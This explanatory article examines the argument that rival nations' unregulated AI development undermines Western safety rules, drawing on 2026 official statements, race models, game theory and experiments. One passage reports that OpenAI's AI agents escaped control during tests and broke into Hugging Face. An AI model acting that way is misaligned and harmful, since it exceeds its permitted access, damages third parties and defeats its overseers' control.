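# Does unregulated AI development abroad undermine Western safety regulation?

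## The argument and what it assumes

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means legal duties on developers to test, report, secure, delay or limit systems that could cause severe harm. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have argued over such duties for several years, and opponents in all three places return to one objection, the race argument. The race argument holds that developers in rival countries, chiefly China and sometimes Russia, do not follow Western rules, so if a government restrains its own developers, those rivals will overtake them. An unbound rival with respect to a given safety rule is a state that is not subject to that rule, or a developer in such a state.

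The objection predates today's AI systems. Around 2023, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks found it in earlier American fights over privacy and antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones unless they had room to innovate in facial recognition. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, applied the objection to AI: "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

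The argument has since become federal policy. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), trace it in *The AI Race Isn't Real* through Donald Trump's second term, which began with the repeal of Joe Biden's order imposing basic safety reporting on AI companies. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Democrats use the argument too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will be behind "everywhere".

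### Models, chips and copies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips. The US uses export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced of these chips.

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can take back. Several strong Chinese models have open weights. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives two examples from the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan that placed both close to the American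 frontier and much cheaper to run.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which transfers part of the capability at lower cost. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of data that models process, from American models. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported the accusation and the agencies' view that the Chinese government may have known.

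### What officials said in September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow the growth of their models' capability. Such deliberate slowing, by law or by agreement, is known as pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within days, but the US government did not.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Vice President JD Vance was more guarded. He wanted to "regulate smartly", but said that the Chinese were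 in a "long-term AI race" and the US had to stay ahead (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*). He had earlier feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the stakes most starkly on 8 September: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He was speaking four days before Amodei's appeal, and Bloomberg read the remark as a reply to people who object to data centres near their homes, so it is a claim about the stakes, not about any safety rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely what a system does matches what people want of it.

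These officials reject less regulation than their slogans suggest. Two days after the CNN interview, Johnson repeated that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", but in the same exchange he called for independent auditors and transparency from developers (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Bessent told a House committee that laboratories should be liable for what they build, without exemption (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

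Vance and Bessent also make a separate complaint, which would apply even if China had no AI industry. Vance described the companies' calls for rules as a "Trojan horse", and Bessent warned of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

The official position accepts voluntary slowdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of it. Johnson said that companies that want to slow down should do so, and Vance said more bluntly in a podcast interview, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). Yet a rival benefits as much from a voluntary delay as from a legally required delay of the same length. The best defence of treating the two differently is probably that a company can resume work as soon as a rival gets close, while Congress is slow to repeal laws.

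### Four premises

Stripped of rhetoric, the race argument is a chain.

1. Rivals are unbound: no comparable rule restrains them.
2. Safety rules slow the developers who obey them.
3. The lead, meaning the months between the leader's reaching a level of capability and the follower's reaching it, is small enough for that slowing to matter.
4. Being overtaken is worse than the harm the rules prevent.

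If all four assumptions hold for a particular rule, a country acting alone should not adopt it. The argument does not apply to the same rule under an agreement that binds both sides, or to a rule that causes no delay. Bessent sees no conflict between racing China and talking to it. The US will propose to China a joint warning system for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

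A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let H be the expected harm that a rule prevents, C the loss a country suffers if a rival overtakes it, and Δp the amount by which the rule raises the probability of being overtaken. Refusing the rule makes sense when

Δp × C > H.

Δp depends on whether rivals are bound, how much delay the rule causes and how long the lead is. The claim that being overtaken is worse than the harm the rule is meant to prevent concerns the comparison as a whole. Officials talk almost entirely about C. Bessent said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". If the loss is that large, even a tiny Δp is reason enough to refuse the rule. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it is strengthened somewhat by the possibility that a rival without safeguards might cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to avert.

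But H can be enormous as well. Amodei, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With a possible catastrophe on both sides of the inequality, the size of C alone can't determine whether it holds, and one has to estimate Δp. None of the September statements contains such an estimate.

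What survives when a premise fails depends on the premise.

If rivals carry a comparable burden, both sides slow down and the gap between them stays roughly the same. The rules need not be identical, but they must delay development by a similar amount. China does pursue its own AI governance, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, but a duty to control a chatbot's political output would not be equivalent to a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

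The objection does not apply to a rule that causes no delay. If the lead is long, a country can accept some delay and stay ahead, so the dispute is over how many months to accept. If the lead is about to vanish anyway, refusing the rule does not save it. The premise about the lead therefore supports the objection only between these extremes, where the rule determines whether the country stays ahead or falls behind.

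If a country could tolerate being overtaken, losing its lead is just one drawback to weigh against the benefits of regulation. Arbel and Tokson take this view, writing that an American lead is worth having but differs little from a lead in any other competitive industry, and that governments regulate drugs and cars without treating every lost month as a national defeat. Even then, a weaker version of the argument still supports choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective rules.

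Arbel and Tokson also question the argument's unstated assumption that each side's speed is independent of the other's. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same type, R1, four months later. If a leader's progress speeds up its followers like this, slowing the leader slows them too, and a rule that delays the leader by six months shortens its lead by less than six months. Arbel and Tokson concede that followers do not always catch up this way. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper.

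Amodei accepts far more of the argument than Arbel and Tokson do. He grants that pacing AI development globally would require China's participation and be much harder to achieve, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026). He believes tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation and theft would slow China enough to widen the lead over it significantly over three to five years. Altman rejected the conditional reasoning itself and, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are.

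### The leakage argument

People often raise a different objection, leakage, alongside the race argument. Leakage occurs when a rule fails to reduce a risk because the regulated activity, or its product, comes from outside the rule's reach. On this view, domestic safety rules are futile because the danger will arrive from abroad even if nobody is overtaken.

Bessent made both arguments in a single interview with the news site Axios. He said the US could not let the Chinese overtake it, then warned of models with 80 or 90 per cent of American capability and no safeguards, which anyone could import anywhere in the world. El Balad reported his remarks in *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*.

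An American developer might build a model that can help users break into computer networks, and add safeguards because the law requires them. If a Chinese developer releases open weights of equal ability a year later without safeguards, attackers will have the tool even though the American lead is still twelve months.

The two arguments call for different remedies. Fear of being overtaken is a reason to go faster. Going faster at home doesn't protect against leakage unless the time gained is used to build defences, and import rules or an agreement with the exporting country would do more. The arguments are even in some tension, because a larger lead doesn't stop a follower that can do grave harm at 80 per cent of the leader's capability.

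Leakage is also a weaker objection to some rules than to others. In the example, the safeguards delayed the danger by a year, which is useful to anyone who has software to repair. The Treasury itself oversees a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, that coordinates the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Some dangers also arise at home. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its AI agents during tests, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A rule on how American laboratories run their tests addresses that risk directly, regardless of what anyone publishes in China.

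### Three contests under one name

"The race" can mean a contest over frontier capability (who builds the strongest models), commercial adoption or military use. Trump and Johnson mostly seem to mean capability. The AI Action Plan is more about adoption, predicting that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. Hegseth was talking about weapons and armies.

A country can lead in some areas of AI competition and trail in others. JPMorgan's analysts judged that the US still led in capability while China competed hard on cost, openness and distribution. Navigating AI Risks had argued years earlier that a country with a research lead still needs a large pool of engineers to apply a technology across its economy and gain the benefits.

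Winning also means something different in each contest. Arbel and Tokson see no end point in the military contest, because weapons spread and a lasting victory would require permanently disabling the other side. In commerce, they find little to stop customers from switching, because there are few network effects, meaning that a product gains little value from others using it. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides of this question. The capability contest is especially urgent because AI systems may soon improve themselves, and a small lead could then compound.

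The distinction matters because a rule can affect one contest without affecting the others. A test before public release delays sales, but it does not stop the developer from using the model internally, and it need not apply to the armed forces. Someone who opposes such a test on military grounds has to explain how it would affect the military contest. They might argue that the same general-purpose models serve both markets and that revenue from one pays for progress in the other.

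For the EU and the UK, "disadvantage" must mean something different because, unlike the US, they have no lead in frontier capability to lose. According to 최 (2026), in *AI 속도조절론 아랑곳 않는 미중… 유럽은 ‘공급망 배제’ 위기*, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that Europe risks being shut out of American and Chinese supply altogether because it lacks its own compute and models. The European version of the race argument is therefore about lost investment, delayed products and growing dependence on foreign suppliers. A European rule can shorten the American lead over China only if American developers have to follow it, which they may if they want to sell in Europe.

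The day before Amodei's appeal, Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote in a post quoted by Exame that those who already have resources can withstand a pause, while a general pause threatens to keep those still catching up from reaching the frontier. A small European developer could make the same complaint.

### Four kinds of rule

Safety rules differ in what they require, and the race argument applies to some much more than to others. Both sides nevertheless tend to talk about "regulation" as if it were one thing.

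Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the government or the public what it does about severe risks. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that California, Illinois and New York have passed such laws, which require leading developers to reveal how they test for catastrophic risks. Developers can keep training models while they prepare these disclosures. Navigating AI Risks expected reporting and audit duties to have minimal effect on the pace of research.

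Testing rules require a developer to examine a model, or let outsiders examine it, before customers get it. The burden is mainly the delay between finishing a model and selling it, and the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. Its size depends on how long the tests take and whether a regulator can refuse permission to release the model.

Security rules require developers to protect model weights and methods from theft. These rules cost money and make researchers' work less convenient, but the race argument, if anything, supports them. Arbel and Tokson describe private AI companies' data centres as easier targets than classified nuclear facilities, and as often inadequately defended against state-backed hackers. A follower that cannot steal a model has to build one, so a good security rule may lengthen the lead.

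Limits on development restrict the growth of AI capability through a moratorium, a ceiling on training compute, or a pause once models reach a set level of danger. These limits are meant to slow development, so nobody needs to prove that they slow those who obey them. The race argument is strongest against such limits, which are what Johnson was rejecting in September. Others have applied the argument much more broadly. The head of a technology trade group once defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "important in the race against China", although a state law that requires only disclosure does very little to reduce anyone's lead.

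## How competition weakens caution: models and experiments

A developer without rivals can test a system for as long as it likes. When a rival is close behind, each gains something by testing less, even when both would prefer a careful race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model that later work on AI races usually refers to.

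### How much safety a lead can buy

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

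A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so conceding is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. Overtaking pays when

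s − d > s(1 − e), that is, when s × e > d.

The leader therefore stays in front only if its safety level is no higher than

s = d / e,

and where d / e comes to 1 or more, it can afford complete safety.

A lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from conceding. With enmity of 0.2, the same lead allows complete safety, while with enmity of 1 the safety level falls to 0.2, equal to the lead.

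The lead here is measured relative to how much a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, not in months. A lead of 1 would equal that entire gain. If precautions slowed both teams half as much, the same head start would be twice as large a lead, and the safety level in the first example would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

Both sides of the regulation debate can use this formula. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, so anyone who trusts American laboratories more than Chinese ones has a safety reason to want a wide gap. But caution also falls as enmity rises, and officials who describe a Chinese win as a total disaster are, in the model's terms, arguing for an enmity close to 1.

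The paper does not consider a law that binds only the leader, but the effect of one can be worked out from its payoffs. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, an unregulated leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the law requires 0.5, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The race argument is most persuasive in this case, because the regulated country loses its lead and everyone is less safe.

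If the law requires complete safety, the follower still wins, but it needs to give up only a fifth of its own precautions. The chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is still 0.4 because avoiding disasters exactly offsets losing the victory. With a lead of only 0.1, it would do better under the strict law than without it (0.45 against 0.2). With enmity of 1, it would always do worse, since a safe win by the rival would then be worth nothing to it. A weak rule for one side can therefore be worse than no rule, even when a strict one would be better. A legislature looking for a compromise would probably not expect this.

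### More teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. That risk depends on what the teams know. The figures below come from putting numbers into their formulas, and assume that the largest possible gap in capability gives a team as much advantage as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
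|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

At both levels of enmity, a race between five teams is more dangerous than a race between two, whatever the teams know about capability. An exception, not shown in the table, occurs when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

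The researchers were surprised to find that teams in the model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Without this information, a team can't tell when a rival is so close that a small cut in precautions would decide the race. If each team already knows its own capability, sharing that knowledge with the others can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the teams are to one another and how much capability matters to winning.

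Taken literally, this result would be an argument against the disclosure rules that several American states have passed, but it depends heavily on the teams all choosing once, at the same time, with no chance to react. Openness looks much better in more recent models, where players can watch each other and respond. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, extends the question to races between countries and examines how incomplete information about unequal rivals affects investment in safety.

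### Restraint when the rival races

Choosing a safety level is a matter of degree, but a government considering a moratorium faces a choice closer to yes or no. Game theorists set out such choices in tables. In the three below, the numbers only rank the outcomes for a country, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The rows show the country's own choices and the columns show its rival's. The rival faces the same table with the roles reversed.

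The prisoner's dilemma is the game that the race argument usually has in view:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get a payoff of 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from joint restraint. A country that restrains itself alone gets the worst outcome. Trusting the rival to hold back doesn't help, because racing still gives the higher payoff if it does. Only a change to the payoffs, such as an agreement with penalties, would lead both countries to choose restraint.

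In the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves, the worst outcome is for both to race:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 2 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

In a game of Chicken, a country that is certain its rival will race should restrain itself, since coming second is better than a shared catastrophe. This is the opposite of the race argument's conclusion. But each side wants the other to back down, so each has an incentive to look as if it never will. A speech about racing at all costs may therefore be a bluff, and if both sides put too much faith in bluffing, neither backs down and the catastrophe happens.

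The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is now the best outcome for each country, so neither would break it to get ahead. Restraining alone is still the worst outcome. Each government does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so evidence about the rival's intentions is very valuable, and a visible first step may be worth the sacrifice if it convinces the other side.

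The three games differ in how the players rank catastrophe against defeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing carries little danger, so each country mainly wants to win and avoid defeat. In chicken, disaster is likely if both countries race, so each would rather lose than have both race. In the stag hunt, even a country that races alone runs a serious risk, so each prefers a shared pause to winning that way. The argument against pausing alone holds in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but only in the prisoner's dilemma is it also an argument against relying on the other side's goodwill.

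In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) find a similar division in a model of two companies that advance until they choose to stop for good. When the danger is low relative to the profit from a better product, a company keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the danger is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states as the players and also distinguishes a race to pre-empt the rival from a game of trust.

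Some leaders of AI companies describe preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't bind either company, though, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same because it too would like its rivals to stop.

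Preferences like these don't guarantee a good outcome. Fudenberg and Koh find that if news of a rival's decision to stop travels slowly, each company wants to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the news is slow enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. They then let each company suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither company gains by changing alone). When trust is moderate, rational play can lead the companies either to stop at once or to continue until disaster.

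That "crazy type" is an extreme version of the unregulated rival in the race argument. Two governments that are both willing to stop can still end up racing because each believes the other won't stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first. When trust is moderate, faster information can make things worse, because each government loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

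### Slowing down without giving up

In the models so far, a player chooses one level of caution, or stops and cannot restart. Pacing instead lets a developer slow down, watch and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published twelve days after Amodei's appeal, models pacing.

In one model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

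The outcome depends on λ, a single number for how dangerous a race is.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at half of full speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At low danger, each company can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, and that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing forever. Governments that see little danger in AI will also race, and calls for cooperation won't change that.

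In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where λ is 0.9, a company has a small lead and could slow down until its rival draws level. Waiting is more profitable if the rival would then slow down too. If the rival would keep racing, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a profit-maximising leader refuse to wait, though it is far smaller than the ruin officials predict.

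In the model, the race argument fails when the danger is high. A leader at the safety line gains from slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the ground it loses. This holds even though the companies count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about what a disaster did to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Faster safety research and more patient companies also make pacing more likely. But a leader already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle may prefer to race for ever, since waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be dangerous throughout.

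Hidden capabilities make pacing harder when the danger is moderate. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see progress only after a delay. If safety knowledge advances at half of full development speed, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing holds only up to a certain delay, beyond which a company gains by cheating. At low danger, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high danger it can survive any delay.

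This is why their view of information differs from that of Armstrong's group. Knowing how capable a rival is tempts a team to be less cautious if it can choose its approach only once. But if both sides can quickly see what the other is doing, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. A rule on reporting internal models would provide both kinds of information, and the second is probably more useful for an agreement about pace.

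### One laboratory's restraint against a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much one of three competing laboratories would achieve by holding back if the others did not. The laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to devote to research on stronger models.

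Two forces push that share up. One is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prospects of all three, but a laboratory deciding whether to speed up weighs only its own part of the loss. The other is the contest for a commercial prize, in which arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5. If all three speed up equally, none improves its odds, but the danger still rises.

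Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, which is how much another month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory accepts it. Under a rule that binds all three laboratories, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent and reflects only impatience. For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 per cent, with the hazard externality adding 0.5 percentage points and the contest adding 7.5.

| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
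|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two race | 0.06% and 35% | different for each | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint thus achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. By the model's formulas, roughly 14 of the 18 points by which the risk falls come from removing the danger of that laboratory's own research. The other four come from its two rivals, which slow down only somewhat because they are still competing with each other for the prize.

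This result supports only part of the race argument. Restraint by one competitor is a poor substitute for restraint by all, as opponents of unilateral rules say. But the rivals in Gan's example do not speed up when one competitor holds back. In general, their response depends on the size of the prize, and with three laboratories a smaller prize would make them speed up. With only two competitors in Gan's model, if one steps back slightly from an even race, the other slows down too, however small the prize.

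In the model, rules about safety effort reduce the risk of catastrophe less than rules about speed do. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety research instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Part of the benefit is lost because the laboratories respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability from 50 to 75 per cent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 in which six American companies promised controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it may lower the risk but doesn't slow the race.

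Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is an extreme version of Arbel and Tokson's point that a leader's progress speeds up its followers. In practice, laboratories publish only some of their findings, and do so late. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

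None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their compute to capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that the contest is strong. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the contest explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of counting, compared with 65 per cent in the main case. The method does not work when that chance is below about 12 per cent. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though those answers do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

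The result depends even more on a less visible assumption, that safety research produces useful knowledge every month, which makes delay valuable. Without that progress, a month of delay would only add a month of exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about controlling advanced AI until it exists will therefore reject the 69-month figure, whatever China does.

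### People playing the race

Models are used to work out what rational players would do. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and put them in a race in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1.0 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in that round. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1.0. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2.0 and Safe earned 0.6.

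The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front won a prize of 100 units, and companies that tied for the lead shared it. Each player's private risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who suffered the setback lost everything, while a loser faced no such risk and kept the earnings from the rounds.

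A little arithmetic shows which game the participants were in. For players who stick to one choice over the expected nine rounds, the average earnings are:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Own choice Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Own choice Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

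At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, since Unsafe is better whatever the other player chooses, and both players do slightly better when both use it. At 60 and 90 per cent the game is a stag hunt, in which two careful players earn far more than two reckless ones, but a careful player with a reckless rival earns the least.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Before collecting the data, they predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a separate test of risk appetite would predict each person's choices. Neither prediction came true. People chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent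 about the direction. According to a caption, Unsafe play was more common at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regression estimates indicate the opposite.

The rival's last move did predict whether a participant chose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the participant would do so rose by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the statistical model. Participants who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

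The finding that people match a rival's recklessness seems fairly solid, but the evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants had higher odds of switching to Unsafe for each step they were behind. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In simpler models it reversed, perhaps because people who like Unsafe get ahead by using it. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they say the patterns don't establish cause and effect. The effect of falling behind needs another experiment.

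A government that fears how a rival will respond to its restraint should hope the rival matches its behavior, because matching can spread caution as well as recklessness. Participants were more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had previously chosen Safe. But matching also means that a single reckless move, or a false report of one, can start a race between two parties who were content to be careful.

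### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models chose Unsafe 22 and 33 per cent of the time.

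Humans and models also differed in ways the averages don't show. A clustering program sorted the sequences into eleven typical patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the humans, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three. The best predictor of the next choice was the rival's last move for humans, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

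In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it led, which resembles the falling-behind effect. When the researchers told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe in 50 per cent of its decisions when it was last and 63 per cent when it led.

The models may not have been able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. That test does not show whether the other seven do better. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of how people or states behave. It does show that the payoffs of a race do not alone determine how a player will act, since eight kinds of player each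 played differently under the same rules.

### From players to governments

None of the participants was a government, and most of the models describe companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. That may be so, but states differ from companies in several ways.

Much of the racing in 2026 is between American companies, and a federal rule could end that part of it without Chinese consent, although nobody can impose a common rule on both governments. Gan's figures give a rough indication of the possible benefit. With two racers instead of three, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 28, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because a national bloc that acts as one might put more resources into the race than its separate companies did. Still, the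 race argument overlooks the fact that some of the pressure on American developers is domestic.

Governments also have different aims from companies. They stand to lose citizens in a catastrophe, not just profits, so they should count more of the danger than the companies in these models do and find restraint more attractive. But they also care about military defeat and national standing, which no commercial prize captures and which push them toward racing. When Vance speaks of enslavement, he describes an enmity of 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival winning.

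The human experiment least resembles the situation governments face. Its setback hit only the winner, so a participant who came second escaped it, whatever risks the two of them had taken. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chose Safe first and then copied a rival who always chose Unsafe would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 units, more than double what staying level would earn. In a real catastrophe, coming second gives no such protection. The participants, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, also played for small stakes, without advisers, voters, treaties or any way to talk to each other.

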